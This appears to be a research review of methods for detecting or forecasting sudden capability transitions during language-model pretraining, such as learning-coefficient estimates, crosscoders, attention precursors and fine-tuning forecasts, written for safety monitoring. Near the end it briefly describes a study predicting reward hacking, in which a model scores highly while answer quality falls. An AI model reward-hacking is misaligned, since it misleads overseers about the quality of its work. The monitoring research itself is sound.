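A frontier developer usually sees one outcome for each training recipe. Suppose the chance of learning some skill is 20% for one generation of models, 50% for the next and 80% for the third. If the developer trains one model per generation, the skill has a 20% chance of first appearing in the first generation, 40% in the second and 32% in the third, and an 8% chance of not appearing at all. The skill seems to jump at an unpredictable generation, although the probability of learning it rose steadily.

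Tests on one model are therefore weaker evidence about the next run than they seem, even if the recipe stays the same. A developer who finds that a model lacks a dangerous skill can be less sure that a copy trained from another seed lacks it too. Small pilot runs have the same problem. If ten runs with different seeds all fail to learn a skill, the true chance of success at that size could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

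Nobody has published dozens of full pretraining runs at frontier scale, so it isn't known how many skills divide frontier models in this way. The larger Pythia models learned the elementary tasks more reliably than the small ones, and frontier models presumably learn such tasks every time. Runs are more likely to differ on skills that a frontier model can only just learn, which would probably include new dangerous capabilities. To forecast such a skill from small models, Zhao and colleagues recommend separately predicting the probability that a run learns it and how well a successful run performs.

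## Can general measurements detect a transition nobody has named?

General measurements have revealed meaningful stages in the training of very small language models, including a change nobody was looking for. In models with billions of parameters, they have mainly revealed a broad reorganization early in training. No published study seems to have used one to detect a single unexpected skill emerging in a large run.

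A developer would want a general measurement to help detect capabilities that nobody foresaw. Progress measures built for a known circuit don't help with this, and neither do token losses on text chosen for a known skill.

### The room around a set of weights

The best-developed general measurement is the local learning coefficient (λ). It measures how tightly the data constrain a model's weights at a checkpoint. The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of models, such as neural networks, in which many weight settings produce the same predictions.

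Suppose a checkpoint sits at the lowest point of a valley in the loss. Take all the nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε higher, and call the volume they fill V(ε). As ε shrinks towards zero, the volume shrinks as

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (ln 1/ε)^(m − 1),

where c is a constant and m is a whole number that adds only a slow correction.

With two weights, u and v, we can work out λ by hand. If the loss rises as u² + v², the low-loss settings form a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1. If the loss instead rises as (u + v)², raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the low-loss settings form a strip. Its width is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½.

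| Loss near the checkpoint | λ | Volume left when ε falls a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | 1 | 1/100 |
| u² + v⁴ | ¾ | 1/32 |
| (u + v)² | ½ | 1/10 |

Each direction with ordinary curvature adds ½ to λ, a direction that makes no difference adds nothing, and a very flat direction adds something in between. The largest possible value is therefore half the number of weights. The steepness of the curve doesn't affect λ, since 100u² + v² also gives λ = 1. λ depends on how many directions the data constrain, so it works as a measure of the model's effective complexity.

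The theory also gives a reason to expect sudden changes. A Bayesian learner with n examples favours the region of weights with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ × ln n.

Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another but a λ that is 10 higher. A Bayesian learner favors the simpler solution until about 9,100 examples and the more complex one after that. But networks trained by gradient descent are not Bayesian learners. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) use this switch as an analogy and acknowledge that the general connection between the two kinds of learning is not yet understood.

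### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly, so researchers sample it. Starting from the checkpoint, they take many small steps. Each step follows the slope of the loss, pulls the weights back towards the starting point and adds random noise. In the long run, this procedure visits a weight setting w with a probability proportional to

exp(−nβ × loss(w) − (γ/2) × distance²),

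where the distance runs from w to the checkpoint. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at the checkpoint).

When a valley curves in d directions and the pull is weak, the samples have an average excess loss of d/(2nβ), so the formula gives the correct value, d/2. In a flatter valley, the average excess loss is lower, and so is the estimate.

The results depend on nβ, which sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss, on γ, which sets the pull towards the checkpoint, and on the step size. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes the trade-off for nβ. A high value keeps the samples close to the checkpoint and reduces bias, but they move less and the estimate gets noisier. A low value lets them cross into another valley, where they no longer reflect the checkpoint. Hoogland and colleagues show that the estimate diverges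 if the steps are too large and never settles if they are too small. They also show that if γ is too low, the samples can reach weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint, which can make the estimate negative.

Hoogland and colleagues also warn that sampler settings which work at the end of training may fail at earlier checkpoints. This is a problem for live monitoring, because a team would have to choose the settings before seeing the later checkpoints. A jump in the curve could then mean either that the model had changed or that the sampler had stopped working.

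### Five stages in a two-layer model

Hoogland and colleagues trained a language model with about 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads for 50,000 steps. They estimated λ throughout the run and looked for plateaus, points where the smoothed curve briefly stopped rising or falling. They used the plateaus to divide training into five stages, and only afterward looked for what had changed in each.

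| Steps | Share of the run | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | 2% | The model learns which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | 11% | It learns common sequences of three and four tokens and starts to use position |
| 6,500–8,500 | 4% | Previous-token heads strengthen |
| 8,500–17,000 | 17% | Induction heads form, and the model gains more from context |
| 17,000–50,000 | 66% | Nothing significant found |

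Runs with other random seeds gave similar divisions. Not all the stages are phase transitions in the sense used here, since the fourth takes up a sixth of the run. The stages also match the changes less closely than the table suggests. For example, some first-layer heads already paid more attention to the previous token in the second stage, and the previous-token heads kept strengthening in the fourth. With enough measurements to choose from, one could probably find something that changes in almost any stretch of early training, but the researchers also looked in the fifth stage and reported finding nothing.

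Their second network shows more clearly what λ could add to a loss curve. This transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, had to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. During two long stages, λ fell while the network kept improving on typical inputs but got worse at handling unusually large ones. Many weights in its normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, went to zero. Simple curvature statistics did not reveal the stage boundaries. But the network also had a fifth stage with no identified change, so a developer using λ as an alarm could learn that something had changed without learning what.

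### Estimates for models with billions of parameters

The largest language models with published estimates of λ are much bigger. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, estimated λ at checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. To check the estimates, they rounded each model's weights to fewer and fewer possible values until its loss rose by 0.5. When λ is high, a smaller share of nearby weight settings keeps the loss low, so the model should tolerate less rounding.

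The results agreed with this. Over much of training, the number of values a model needed rose almost linearly with the estimated λ, with an R² of 0.98 for the models shown in the main comparison. This is good evidence that the estimates capture something real about large models. But both quantities rose during training, which makes them easy to fit with a line. The researchers also excluded some checkpoints from the fits and didn't test whether λ marks the arrival of any skill. The main limitations they name are sensitivity to settings and the likely gap between estimated and true values.

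The estimate could be very far from the λ in the definition. In the two-layer language model, Hoogland and colleagues set nβ to about 22. The model's vocabulary has 5,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly gives a loss of 8.5. Even if the sampling reduced the model to uniform guessing, the estimate would stay below 190, while the theoretical maximum of λ for 3 million weights is 1.5 million. Researchers can compare such estimates between checkpoints, but they shouldn't treat them as values of λ itself.

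Estimates of λ can be checked against the true value only for special networks, such as deep linear networks, which have many layers but compute only a linear function. *From Global to Local* (2025) tests samplers on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million parameters. Samplers that adapt the step size to each weight did best. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the same samplers work on transformers.

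Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, report a more basic problem. In Pythia 1B, standard sampling moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples described a wide region around the model rather than its immediate surroundings. When the pull toward the original weights was strong enough to prevent this, the loss had almost no effect on where the samples went.

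Measuring would also take substantial compute on a frontier run. For the two-layer model, Hoogland and colleagues took 4,000 sampling steps per checkpoint, each on a batch of 100 texts. With texts of 8,000 tokens, that would be 3.2 billion tokens per checkpoint. The K2 Team wrote a checkpoint every 5 billion tokens, so measuring all of them would add roughly 64% to the compute of the run, assuming a larger model needs no more steps. Sampling less or measuring fewer checkpoints would reduce this. For their additional runs, Hoogland and colleagues used fewer chains of steps and needed about two hours of computing on Google's TPU chips per run.

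### Susceptibilities

The local learning coefficient gives one number for the whole network. Susceptibilities give a number for each pairing of a network component with a token in its context. Each number measures how the component responds to a slight increase in that token's weight in the data. The term "susceptibility" comes from physics, where it describes how a material responds to a weak external field.

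Researchers don't have to change the data to compute this response. They can vary the weights of one attention head at random, mostly in ways that do little harm, and see which tokens are affected. Apart from a constant factor, the susceptibility is

χ = −Cov(increase in average loss, loss on this token − average loss),

where Cov is the covariance over the random variations. If the variations that hurt the model overall hurt this token even more, χ is negative, which suggests that the head helps to predict the token. A positive χ suggests that the head makes the token less likely.

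In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) applied this to the same two-layer model. The model has 16 attention heads, so each token in its context gets a list of 16 numbers. They used the UMAP algorithm to plot these lists as points on a flat map, with similar lists close together, and compared the maps at four checkpoints.

At step 900, the tokens formed a thin band with little visible order. By the end of training, the band had separated into regions for the beginnings of words, the ends of words, numbers, brackets and other types of token. Tokens that an induction head could predict moved away from the rest while the induction circuit formed.

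In the maps, spaces, line breaks and tabs also unexpectedly split off from the main body to form what Wang and colleagues call a "spacing fin". They link it to a mechanism for counting spacing tokens that earlier studies of this model had not found. Some of these tokens began to separate between steps 900 and 9,000, and the overall structure was similar in all four training runs. This is the clearest example so far of a general method detecting a development that nobody had named.

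The fin is still a modest example. Spacing was one of eight categories the researchers used to colour the points, which made the fin easier to recognize. The model's reduced vocabulary also treats many spaces as separate tokens, so spacing mattered more than usual. Most of the variation between tokens was unrelated to specialized heads. A single direction, roughly a token's average susceptibility across all heads, explained 99% of the variance at step 900 and 95% at the end of training, when the interesting structure was in the remaining 5%.

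The method considers one head at a time, so a model with 4,096 heads would need 256 times as many sets of calculations at each checkpoint, and each set would run on a much larger network.

### Following features with crosscoders

A crosscoder looks for changes in what a network represents. It builds on the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into a small number of active features from a large dictionary. A feature might respond to plural nouns, for example. But if researchers fit a separate dictionary to each checkpoint, feature 500 in one may have nothing to do with feature 500 in the next. A crosscoder fits one dictionary to several checkpoints at once:

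activity at checkpoint c ≈ b(c) + Σ fᵢ × dᵢ(c), summed over all features i.

Each feature has a strength fᵢ on a given token, which is the same for all checkpoints, and a direction dᵢ(c), which can change from one checkpoint to another. If dᵢ(c) is near zero at one checkpoint and long at the next, the feature emerged between them.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from three open models with about 1 billion parameters each. Each crosscoder learned 16,384 features from the middle layer. In Pythia 1B, accuracy on matching verbs to their subjects rose from about 50% after 128 million tokens to over 90% after 4 billion. The researchers estimated how much each feature contributed to choosing the right verb at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens.

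Features that mattered early often detected pieces of words, such as "-ans" in "vans". A feature for plural nouns that refer to people had 2% of its total effect at the first checkpoint, 68% at the second and 30% at the last. Features for prepositions and for nouns made from verbs, such as "performance", mattered mainly at the end. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the models moved from specific tokens towards more general concepts. The three checkpoints show the order of these changes but are too few to show how abrupt they were.

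The method could in principle run without naming a skill, since the lengths of dᵢ(c) don't depend on any task. But Bayazit and colleagues chose the checkpoints partly by accuracy on grammar tests and chose the features by their effect on those tests. They did this because it's hard to tell which features matter when comparing the whole dictionary. A developer looking for an unknown skill would have the same problem.

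*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used many more checkpoints, 32 each from OLMo-2-7B and three Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. It fitted a crosscoder to the readout, the matrix that turns a model's final internal state into a score for each possible next token. This requires only the saved weights, without running any text through the model.

To find the period of greatest change, they combined six measurements, including how much features grew and how far their directions turned, and tested whether the changes coincided more than they would if each curve were shifted randomly in time. In all three Pythia models, this period ran from step 512 to about step 1,600, or 0.4 to 1.1% of training. In the smallest, with 160 million parameters, the readout began to separate categories of meaning, such as words for animals, at about the same time. OLMo-2-7B had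 a similar peak at 1 to 3% of its main training phase, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

The early window in Pythia is evidence that a general method can find a reorganization in a model with billions of parameters. Its cause is harder to determine. It could be the formation of induction heads, which occurs at around step 1,000 in these models, or the learning rate, which peaks at step 1,430. To test the second explanation, He and colleagues halved the warm-up in 31-million-parameter models and found that this did not change when features typically peaked. Raising the readout's learning rate made features peak earlier.

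Some of the finer detail depends on the choice of checkpoints. In Pythia 1B, 24% of features appeared early and then faded, but that share fell to 0.02% when the researchers left out the checkpoints before step 256. The score is also higher when several kinds of change happen together across the whole readout, so it is better suited to detecting broad reorganizations than the arrival of one skill.

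### The path of the weights

Another approach looks only at how the weights move, not at the data or the features. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, Xu (2026) takes the last 10 to 30 weight updates and calculates how much of the movement lies along each of a few main directions. When these directions are ranked by strength, the largest ratio between neighbours marks a gap between the dominant movements and the rest. Xu proposes that phase transitions happen when this gap opens or closes.

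Xu reports gap changes before grokking in all 24 runs with weight decay and in one of 24 without it. The models had from 150,000 to 124 million parameters. The measure is attractive because comparing 10 updates produces only a 10-by-10 table, however large the model. But the evidence comes from a recent preprint by one author, and the gap looks weak in the largest model, GPT-2. The theory assumes that the dominant directions are much stronger than the rest, but the ratio in GPT-2 was only about 1.12, compared with 1.79 in a smaller model trained on children's stories. The number of dominant directions, never more than three, also depended on the training algorithm. Three directions are unlikely to separate the thousands of skills that a model is learning at once.

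### Does one number blur?

The local learning coefficient, λ, should smooth out in larger models, as the loss does. If each skill uses its own weights, λ is the sum of the skills' contributions. With thousands of skills changing at overlapping times, the plateaus that marked the stages in the two-layer model would disappear. Contributions can also cancel out, since λ fell in the two-layer model while the previous-token heads strengthened, and in a larger model a fall like this could hide a rise elsewhere. Hoogland and colleagues expect only "macroscopic" changes, such as the emergence of in-context learning, to be visible in λ.

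In theory, λ has an advantage over the loss in detecting rare skills. A rare skill affects few tokens, so the valley it creates is shallow, but λ doesn't depend on how steep the valley is. The skill therefore adds as much to λ as a common one that constrains the same number of directions. If every skill added equally to λ, the 10,000th would raise it by 0.01%, while in the quantization model with a = 0.5, the same skill lowers the excess loss by 0.005%.

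Estimation removes much of this advantage. For a valley with ordinary curvature, each direction contributes

½ × x / (1 + x), where x = nβ × curvature / γ.

A direction with x = 10 contributes 0.45, close to the full ½. If a skill is a thousand times rarer and its valley a thousand times shallower, x is 0.01 and the contribution is 0.005, so the estimate again gives rare skills little weight. Raising nβ a thousandfold would make the two contributions nearly equal, but it would also make sampling harder. Ji and colleagues calculated this curvature part directly in Pythia 1B and found no natural setting at which it levels off. Even at high values of nβ/γ, increasing that ratio tenfold made the curvature part about four times as large.

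### One component or one kind of text

Measuring λ for one component at a time should reduce the blurring, since fewer skills depend on each component. Ji and colleagues measured it for all 144 attention heads and MLP blocks of Pythia 1B at 154 checkpoints. They used strings of nested brackets, in which the model has to predict the right closing bracket. They had removed or altered components to identify the 26 that carry out this task, so they could compare the λ measurements with an independent result.

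The first measurement was the total curvature of the loss around each component. Changes in this curvature between checkpoints had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the component's effect on the predictions. But most of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, which splitting the network into components had not removed. Comparing each component's curvature with the typical effect across all components still gave a correlation of 0.50.

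An estimate closer to λ, which counts constrained directions, was more specific. Its changes had a correlation of 0.40 with the component's own effect and only 0.13 with the typical effect. But the correlation with the component's own effect was only 0.09 for the 26 components inside the circuit, where the estimate mattered most, compared with 0.47 for the 118 outside it. Ji and colleagues explain that the circuit components grew stronger along directions that the data already constrained, so the count barely changed. Adding up separate curvatures also did not predict the effect of removing all eight heads in the first layer, which could partly replace one another.

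This did not test whether the method can detect an unknown transition, because the researchers chose the bracket strings in advance and the model learned the task gradually and incompletely, reaching about 60% accuracy on closing brackets. On brackets in natural text, the agreement between the sampled estimate of λ and the effect of removing a component fell from 0.64 to 0.16 at the final checkpoint, so the result may depend on choosing the right data.

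Restricting the data should help more with rare skills. If a skill matters for one token in a million overall but one in a thousand in chemistry papers, measuring λ on those papers makes its valley a thousand times steeper relative to the others. A developer could do this for broad subjects without naming any skill. But tracking token losses on the same papers takes much less compute, so λ is worth measuring only if it reveals changes that don't show up in the losses, as it did in the linear-regression network.

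Finer measurements also produce more false alarms. A model with 4,096 heads and 4,400 checkpoints would give about 18 million readings for a single kind of text. If one in 10,000 looked like a transition by chance, the team would have to investigate about 1,800 alarms. The team could reduce that number by requiring several neighbouring checkpoints or related components to change together, but it might then miss a real change confined to a few components.

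Researchers could test all of these methods by training a model on ordinary text mixed with a rare artificial task that it learns suddenly. Analysts who don't know the task would try to identify from the checkpoints when something changed, in which components and on which tokens. Researchers could start with models small enough to train many times, then add more artificial tasks until the changes overlap.

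## Has any warning signal worked before the event?

Nobody seems to have published a case in which a warning signal, observed during a large training run, predicted a new capability before it appeared. In small models, several internal structures form before the behaviour they support, but researchers identified them only after training. The closest thing to a working forecast used weak models fine-tuned on a task to predict how good a model must be before it begins to succeed at that task without fine-tuning, but the stronger models used to check the prediction already existed.

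### Looking back and predicting

In a retrospective test, researchers look for a warning signal before a transition they already know happened. In a prospective test, they record a prediction before anyone knows the outcome. A held-out test lies between the two. Researchers fit a method to some models, then predict the results of other models that have already finished training, without using those results. The formula for when induction heads form passed a held-out test.

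Retrospective tests tend to make a signal look more useful than it would be to a team watching a live run. Researchers can try many measurements and report the one that moved first. They also mostly study runs in which the transition occurred, so they can measure how often the signal precedes a transition but not how often it gives a false alarm, which the team would also need to know.

Barez and colleagues judge nearly all the early-warning evidence to be retrospective. A complete system, as they describe it, would measure a chosen quantity at each checkpoint and compare it with a range fixed in advance. If the value left that range, the developer would change the training or return to an earlier checkpoint, then test whether the unwanted ability had gone and stayed away. Barez and colleagues know of no published system that does all of this at scale, though companies may have internal systems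 they haven't described. The K2 Team's monitor can also roll back a run, but it reacts to abnormal loss rather than new abilities.

### Attention before grammar

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the clearest cases of a structure forming inside a model before the related behaviour appears. The researchers trained BERT-base, a model with about 110 million parameters that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. In a phrase such as "builds ugly nests", grammar links "ugly" to "nests" and "nests" to "builds". Some of BERT's attention heads specialize in links like these. For each type of link, the researchers took the head that identified it best and counted how often it attended most strongly to the correct word. They measured grammatical ability with the BLiMP sentence pairs.

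In all three runs, the attention score jumped within a brief window, and BLiMP accuracy rose sharply afterwards. Both changes happened during a steep drop in the loss, between about steps 20,000 and 30,000, so the jump came at most about 10,000 steps before the rise in accuracy, or 1% of the million steps planned for each run.

The loss began its steep drop just as the attention score jumped, so someone watching only the loss would have known equally early that something was happening. The attention score would have added what was changing. Part of the lead would also have gone into confirming the jump. Chen and colleagues date each change to the step t at which

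[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

is largest, where f is the score and Δ a fixed number of steps. Computing this for step t requires a measurement from Δ steps later. With a Δ of 5,000, that uses up half of a 10,000-step lead, and only the complete run can show that no later value is larger.

The best evidence that the attention structure matters comes from interfering with it. When Chen and colleagues penalized attention between grammatically linked words throughout training, neither change clearly occurred, and BLiMP accuracy after 100,000 steps was 67%, compared with 74% in normal training. Rewarding the same attention did not raise accuracy above 74%, and it made the loss much worse. Across 25 BERT models that another group trained from different seeds, the attention score did not correlate with grammatical ability. The timing of the jump therefore seems informative, but not the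 height of the score.

With the penalty applied, the model went through a different transition near step 6,000, apparently towards another way of using context. Removing the penalty during this transition produced the worst models on every measure, while removing it well before or after did limited harm or even helped. If this holds more widely, a team that changes training as soon as it sees a transition could damage the model.

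### Recall before facts

In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter transformer on biographies of invented people. Each person had a name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. To distinguish knowledge from memorized sentences, they tested the model on each person using wordings it had never seen for that person.

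The model quickly learned which cities, companies and dates occur, but not whom they belong to. A model that knows only this has a loss of about 6.8 per attribute, given the lengths of the lists from which the researchers drew the attributes. The loss stayed at this level for a long time, then fell as the model learned about individuals. The same three phases appeared in models with up to 400 million parameters.

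During the plateau, the model attended more and more to the person's name when it was about to predict an attribute. To test whether this mattered, Zucchet and colleagues restarted training from the original weights but supplied the attention patterns of a partly trained copy. The later in the plateau the copy came from, the faster the new model learned. When the copy came from after the plateau, the new model learned without a plateau. Their explanation is that until the model attends to the name, errors in predicting the attribute barely change the parts of the network that process the name, so the model stores facts inefficiently.

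In this setting, a signal could precede the transition by most of the plateau's length, which grows almost in proportion to the number of people. But the attention patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained network, because the model began by attending to the words that show which attribute comes next. A team that expected steady progress would have misread these early checkpoints.

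Training on ordinary text would probably give less warning. The plateau became shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, as they do in real text. A model can presumably also use an existing recall circuit for new facts. If so, it could learn a dangerous fact late in training without another plateau beforehand. The phases also appeared in a recurrent network, which has no such attention patterns to measure.

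### Progress during a plateau

While the loss curve is flat, the network may be improving internally, or it may be searching at random until it happens on a solution. In the second case, no measurement can show how close it is to finding one.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, examined this question using parity tasks, in which the answer depends on a few hidden positions in a string of bits. With three relevant positions out of 50, there are 19,600 possible sets. Various networks learned such tasks abruptly after a long plateau. Their analysis shows that the slope of the loss differs slightly between relevant and irrelevant positions. This difference gradually strengthens the correct solution while loss and error hardly change, so training does not find the right set by chance.

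This result shows that a progress measure can exist for a task that looks like pure search. It doesn't provide one for an unknown task, because the most direct measurement compares the weights on the relevant positions with the other weights, which requires knowing the answer. Restricted and excluded loss, the progress measures for modular addition, also require knowing the answer.

Some researchers have looked for signs that don't depend on the solution. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) proposes oscillations in the early loss as a sign that a network will later grok. It attributes them to the weights escaping from steep regions around local optima. The signal is easy to collect, since every developer records the loss. But it predicts whether a small network will eventually generalize, and in a large run the loss can oscillate for many other reasons.

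Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, proposes a measure that uses only a network's internal states, without labelled examples. A simple statistical model describes these states as a set of round clusters of equal width, whose centres start at the same point. As the states spread out, a single pile describes them less and less well. The centres begin to separate when

β × (largest variance of the states in any direction) > 1,

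where β is one divided by the variance of a cluster.

In a network learning arithmetic modulo 97, the product passed 1 within about 40 steps. By step 100 the measure already placed the network in the stage before grokking, about 8,400 steps before test accuracy rose. However, the crossing does not predict when the change will come. The wait scaled as weight decay to the power −1.23, so halving the decay made the wait about 2.3 times as long. Without weight decay, none of three networks left the plateau. The signal is therefore hard to act on, because it appears at the start of training and the change may follow soon or never.

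The measure was better at detecting when a model was deteriorating. In one image model whose internal states gradually collapsed towards each other, it changed eight epochs before clustering accuracy did. Yang also applied it to activations from a 160-million-parameter language model, but only after that model had finished training. These claims come from a recent single-author preprint, so independent runs would be valuable.

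### Forecasts from fine-tuning

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) ask how good a future model must be before it starts to succeed at a task on which every current model scores at chance. This is much closer to the question a developer would ask.

Their method relies on the fact that fine-tuning a weak model on examples of a task can lift it above chance. They describe performance on the task as

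performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is the model's pretraining loss, B its score before it improves, and A the slope afterwards. E is the loss at which improvement begins. Fine-tuning raises E, which means that weaker models can do the task, and more examples raise it further. The relationship is approximately

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C,

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are constants. After fitting the constants to many fine-tuned checkpoints, the researchers set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The result estimates where a model will begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

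They tested this on OpenLLaMA, an open model family. They fitted the formula to checkpoints with 3 billion parameters, then compared its predictions with the point at which models with 7 and 13 billion parameters began to improve. The predicted loss at that point was within 0.1 of the observed loss on all four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics problems), a test of commonsense questions, and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical).

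To test how early the method works, they then left out the later 3-billion-parameter checkpoints. The table gives the lead in compute and the equivalent time, assuming frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year.

| Benchmark | Lead in training compute | Equivalent time between frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times | 11 months |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times | 10 months |
| CoLA | 2.3 times | 6 months |
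| Commonsense questions | 1.9 times | 5 months |

The conversion holds only if the same ratios apply at the frontier, where nobody has published a test of the method. Still, a warning months ahead would be far more useful than one hours ahead, because a developer could prepare safeguards before starting the next model.

This is a good held-out test, but an easier one than a forecast made in advance. Snell and colleagues compared several formulas on the same four benchmarks, so they may have preferred this one partly because it fit the known answers. On GSM8K, one prediction failed even though another, made with less compute, had succeeded. An error of 0.1 in the loss can also be large. They estimate that lowering the loss of Meta's Llama 2 models by 0.15 would require going from 70 to about 325 billion parameters. At that scale, a forecast could count as successful and still be wrong about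 the required size by a factor of two to three, though many of their actual errors were well below 0.1.

Snell and colleagues also made a prediction for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems of which the three Llama 2 models solved between 0.04% and 0.16%. They used fine-tuned versions of these models to predict that a model trained on the same data would begin to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because it would require a larger Llama 2 model, so the prediction is not yet evidence that the method works.

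The method predicts the loss at which performance starts to rise, not how suddenly it rises afterwards. It could in principle be used within a single run, because models of different sizes performed similarly at the same loss. For a model of fixed size, compute grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so a fourfold lead in compute would mean forecasting the threshold after a quarter of the tokens needed to reach it. Changes to the data or learning rate during the run could easily make the forecast wrong.

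To use this method for a dangerous capability, a developer would have to collect examples of the task, often several hundred or more, and fine-tune models on them. The developer would need to know which capability to look for and to keep the fine-tuned models secure. The method may also work less well for agents, whose tasks combine many skills. Snell and colleagues do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change that pretraining would have brought later or merely reveals an ability the model already has.

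OpenAI has made predictions across a thousandfold increase in compute, but these were for tasks on which the smaller models already scored above chance. Predicting how a visible trend will continue is much easier than predicting when one will begin.

### Which passages will a model memorize?

In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tried to forecast which passages of the training data a model would be able to repeat word for word. A developer might want to know this before training a large model on text that contains personal information.

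"Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models" counts a training passage as memorized if a Pythia model, given the first 32 tokens, produces the next 32 exactly. It uses a smaller model, or an early checkpoint of the same model, to predict which passages the finished 12-billion-parameter model will memorize. Precision is the share of predicted passages that the final model did memorize. Recall is the share of passages memorized by the final model that the predictor had identified.

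| Predictor | Share of the final model's compute | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70-million model | 0.6% | 96% | 20% |
| 1.4-billion model | 12% | 93% | 55% |
| 6.9-billion model | 58% | 88% | 80% |
| Own checkpoint, early | 16% | 92% | 50% |
| Own checkpoint, middle | 58% | 91% | 71% |
| Own checkpoint, late | 86% | 94% | 92% |

The compute shares are approximate. An earlier draft had reported much higher recall for the checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code.

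If a small model has memorized a passage, the large one almost certainly will too, but a small model's failure to memorize a passage is little evidence that the large one will also fail. The 1.4-billion-parameter model missed 45% of the passages that the large one memorized. For privacy, misses are the more harmful error, because the developer then trains a full model that can leak the text. Biderman and colleagues therefore advise against relying on much smaller models to predict memorization.

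Memorizing one passage is not a phase transition in the sense used here, but a warning signal for capabilities could also be right nearly every time it appears and still miss half of the events. A retrospective study that starts from a few well-known transitions could easily fail to reveal this weakness.

### More recent forecasts

Newer studies mostly forecast something other than a transition in pretraining. Barez and colleagues describe one by Jones and colleagues (2025), who study rare harmful answers. They test a model on a limited number of prompts and use the highest probabilities of a harmful answer to estimate the risk when users send up to a thousand times as many prompts. A developer can use this method to estimate what a finished model may do after release, but not to predict what a model in training is about to learn.

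The survey also covers a 2026 study by Abahana and colleagues that predicts reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score highly while the quality of its answers falls. Its predictor achieved a ROC-AUC of 0.82, which means it would rank a case that leads to reward hacking as riskier than one that doesn't 82% of the time. That is well above chance, but it doesn't measure how many of the alarms would be right when reward hacking is rare.

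### Hypothetical example: a 90-day run

Suppose a frontier run takes 90 days and a signal appears 1% of the run before a dangerous ability, about the largest lead in the BERT experiment. The team then has

0.01 × 90 days × 24 hours ≈ 22 hours.

How much of this warning time is usable depends on how often the developer saves a copy of the weights (a checkpoint). The K2 Team's schedule of one checkpoint every 5,000 steps implies 220 checkpoints for its 32-billion-parameter run. If the developer keeps that many, they are almost ten hours apart. In the worst case, the signal appears just after a checkpoint, so the developer first sees it ten hours later. Waiting for the next checkpoint to confirm it takes another ten hours, which leaves about two hours to analyse the result and decide whether to stop a very expensive run.

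Saving a checkpoint every 250 steps would reduce the gap to half an hour. Analysis would then be the bottleneck, and only measurements that finish within a few hours would help. The team could also pause the run at the first warning and investigate without time pressure, which would be reasonable if false alarms were rare.

### Hypothetical example: 10,000 transitions

Suppose that the same run contains 10,000 transitions that a detector could pick up, and that five of them matter for safety. The detector catches all five and wrongly flags only 1% of the other 9,995. The share of its alarms that are right is

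5 / (5 + 0.01 × 9,995) ≈ 5%.

The team would get about 105 alarms in 90 days, and 100 of them would be false. Pausing for a day to investigate each one would more than double the length of the run. For half the alarms to be right, the detector could wrongly flag no more than 0.05% of the harmless transitions.

A second test could filter out false alarms. If it confirmed all five true alarms and only 1% of the false ones, one false alarm would remain, and five of the six confirmed alarms would be right. This works only if the two tests make different mistakes, and two measurements of the same attention heads probably wouldn't. Fine-tuning the checkpoint on a suspected skill might be a better second test because it measures behaviour, but someone would first have to guess the skill from the alarm.

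Nobody knows how many transitions a frontier run contains or how many matter, so these numbers are only illustrative. None of the studies of internal precursors measured how often its signal would give a false alarm in a large and varied run, so a detector that looks excellent on a single known transition could be useless there.

### The signals compared

Every method that has passed even a partial held-out test requires the developer to name a target. For signals that could reveal an unknown change, researchers have run only retrospective tests.

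| Signal | Known target needed? | Largest model tested | Lead shown | Cost in a large run | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention between grammatically linked words | Yes | 110 million parameters | At most about 1% of the planned run | Low | Retrospective |
| Attention to names before factual recall | Yes | 44 million | Up to the length of the plateau | Low | Retrospective |
| Hidden progress on parity tasks | Yes | Small networks | During the plateau | Low if the solution is known | Retrospective |
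| Restricted and excluded loss | Yes | One-layer transformer | Thousands of steps | Low if the mechanism is known | Retrospective |
| Early loss oscillations | No | Small networks | From early training until grokking | Very low | Retrospective |
| Yang's cluster measure | No | Small networks | 8,400 steps in one task, but no date for the change | Low | Retrospective |
| Expert-routing measures | Only a subject area | 7 billion | None | Low | Retrospective |
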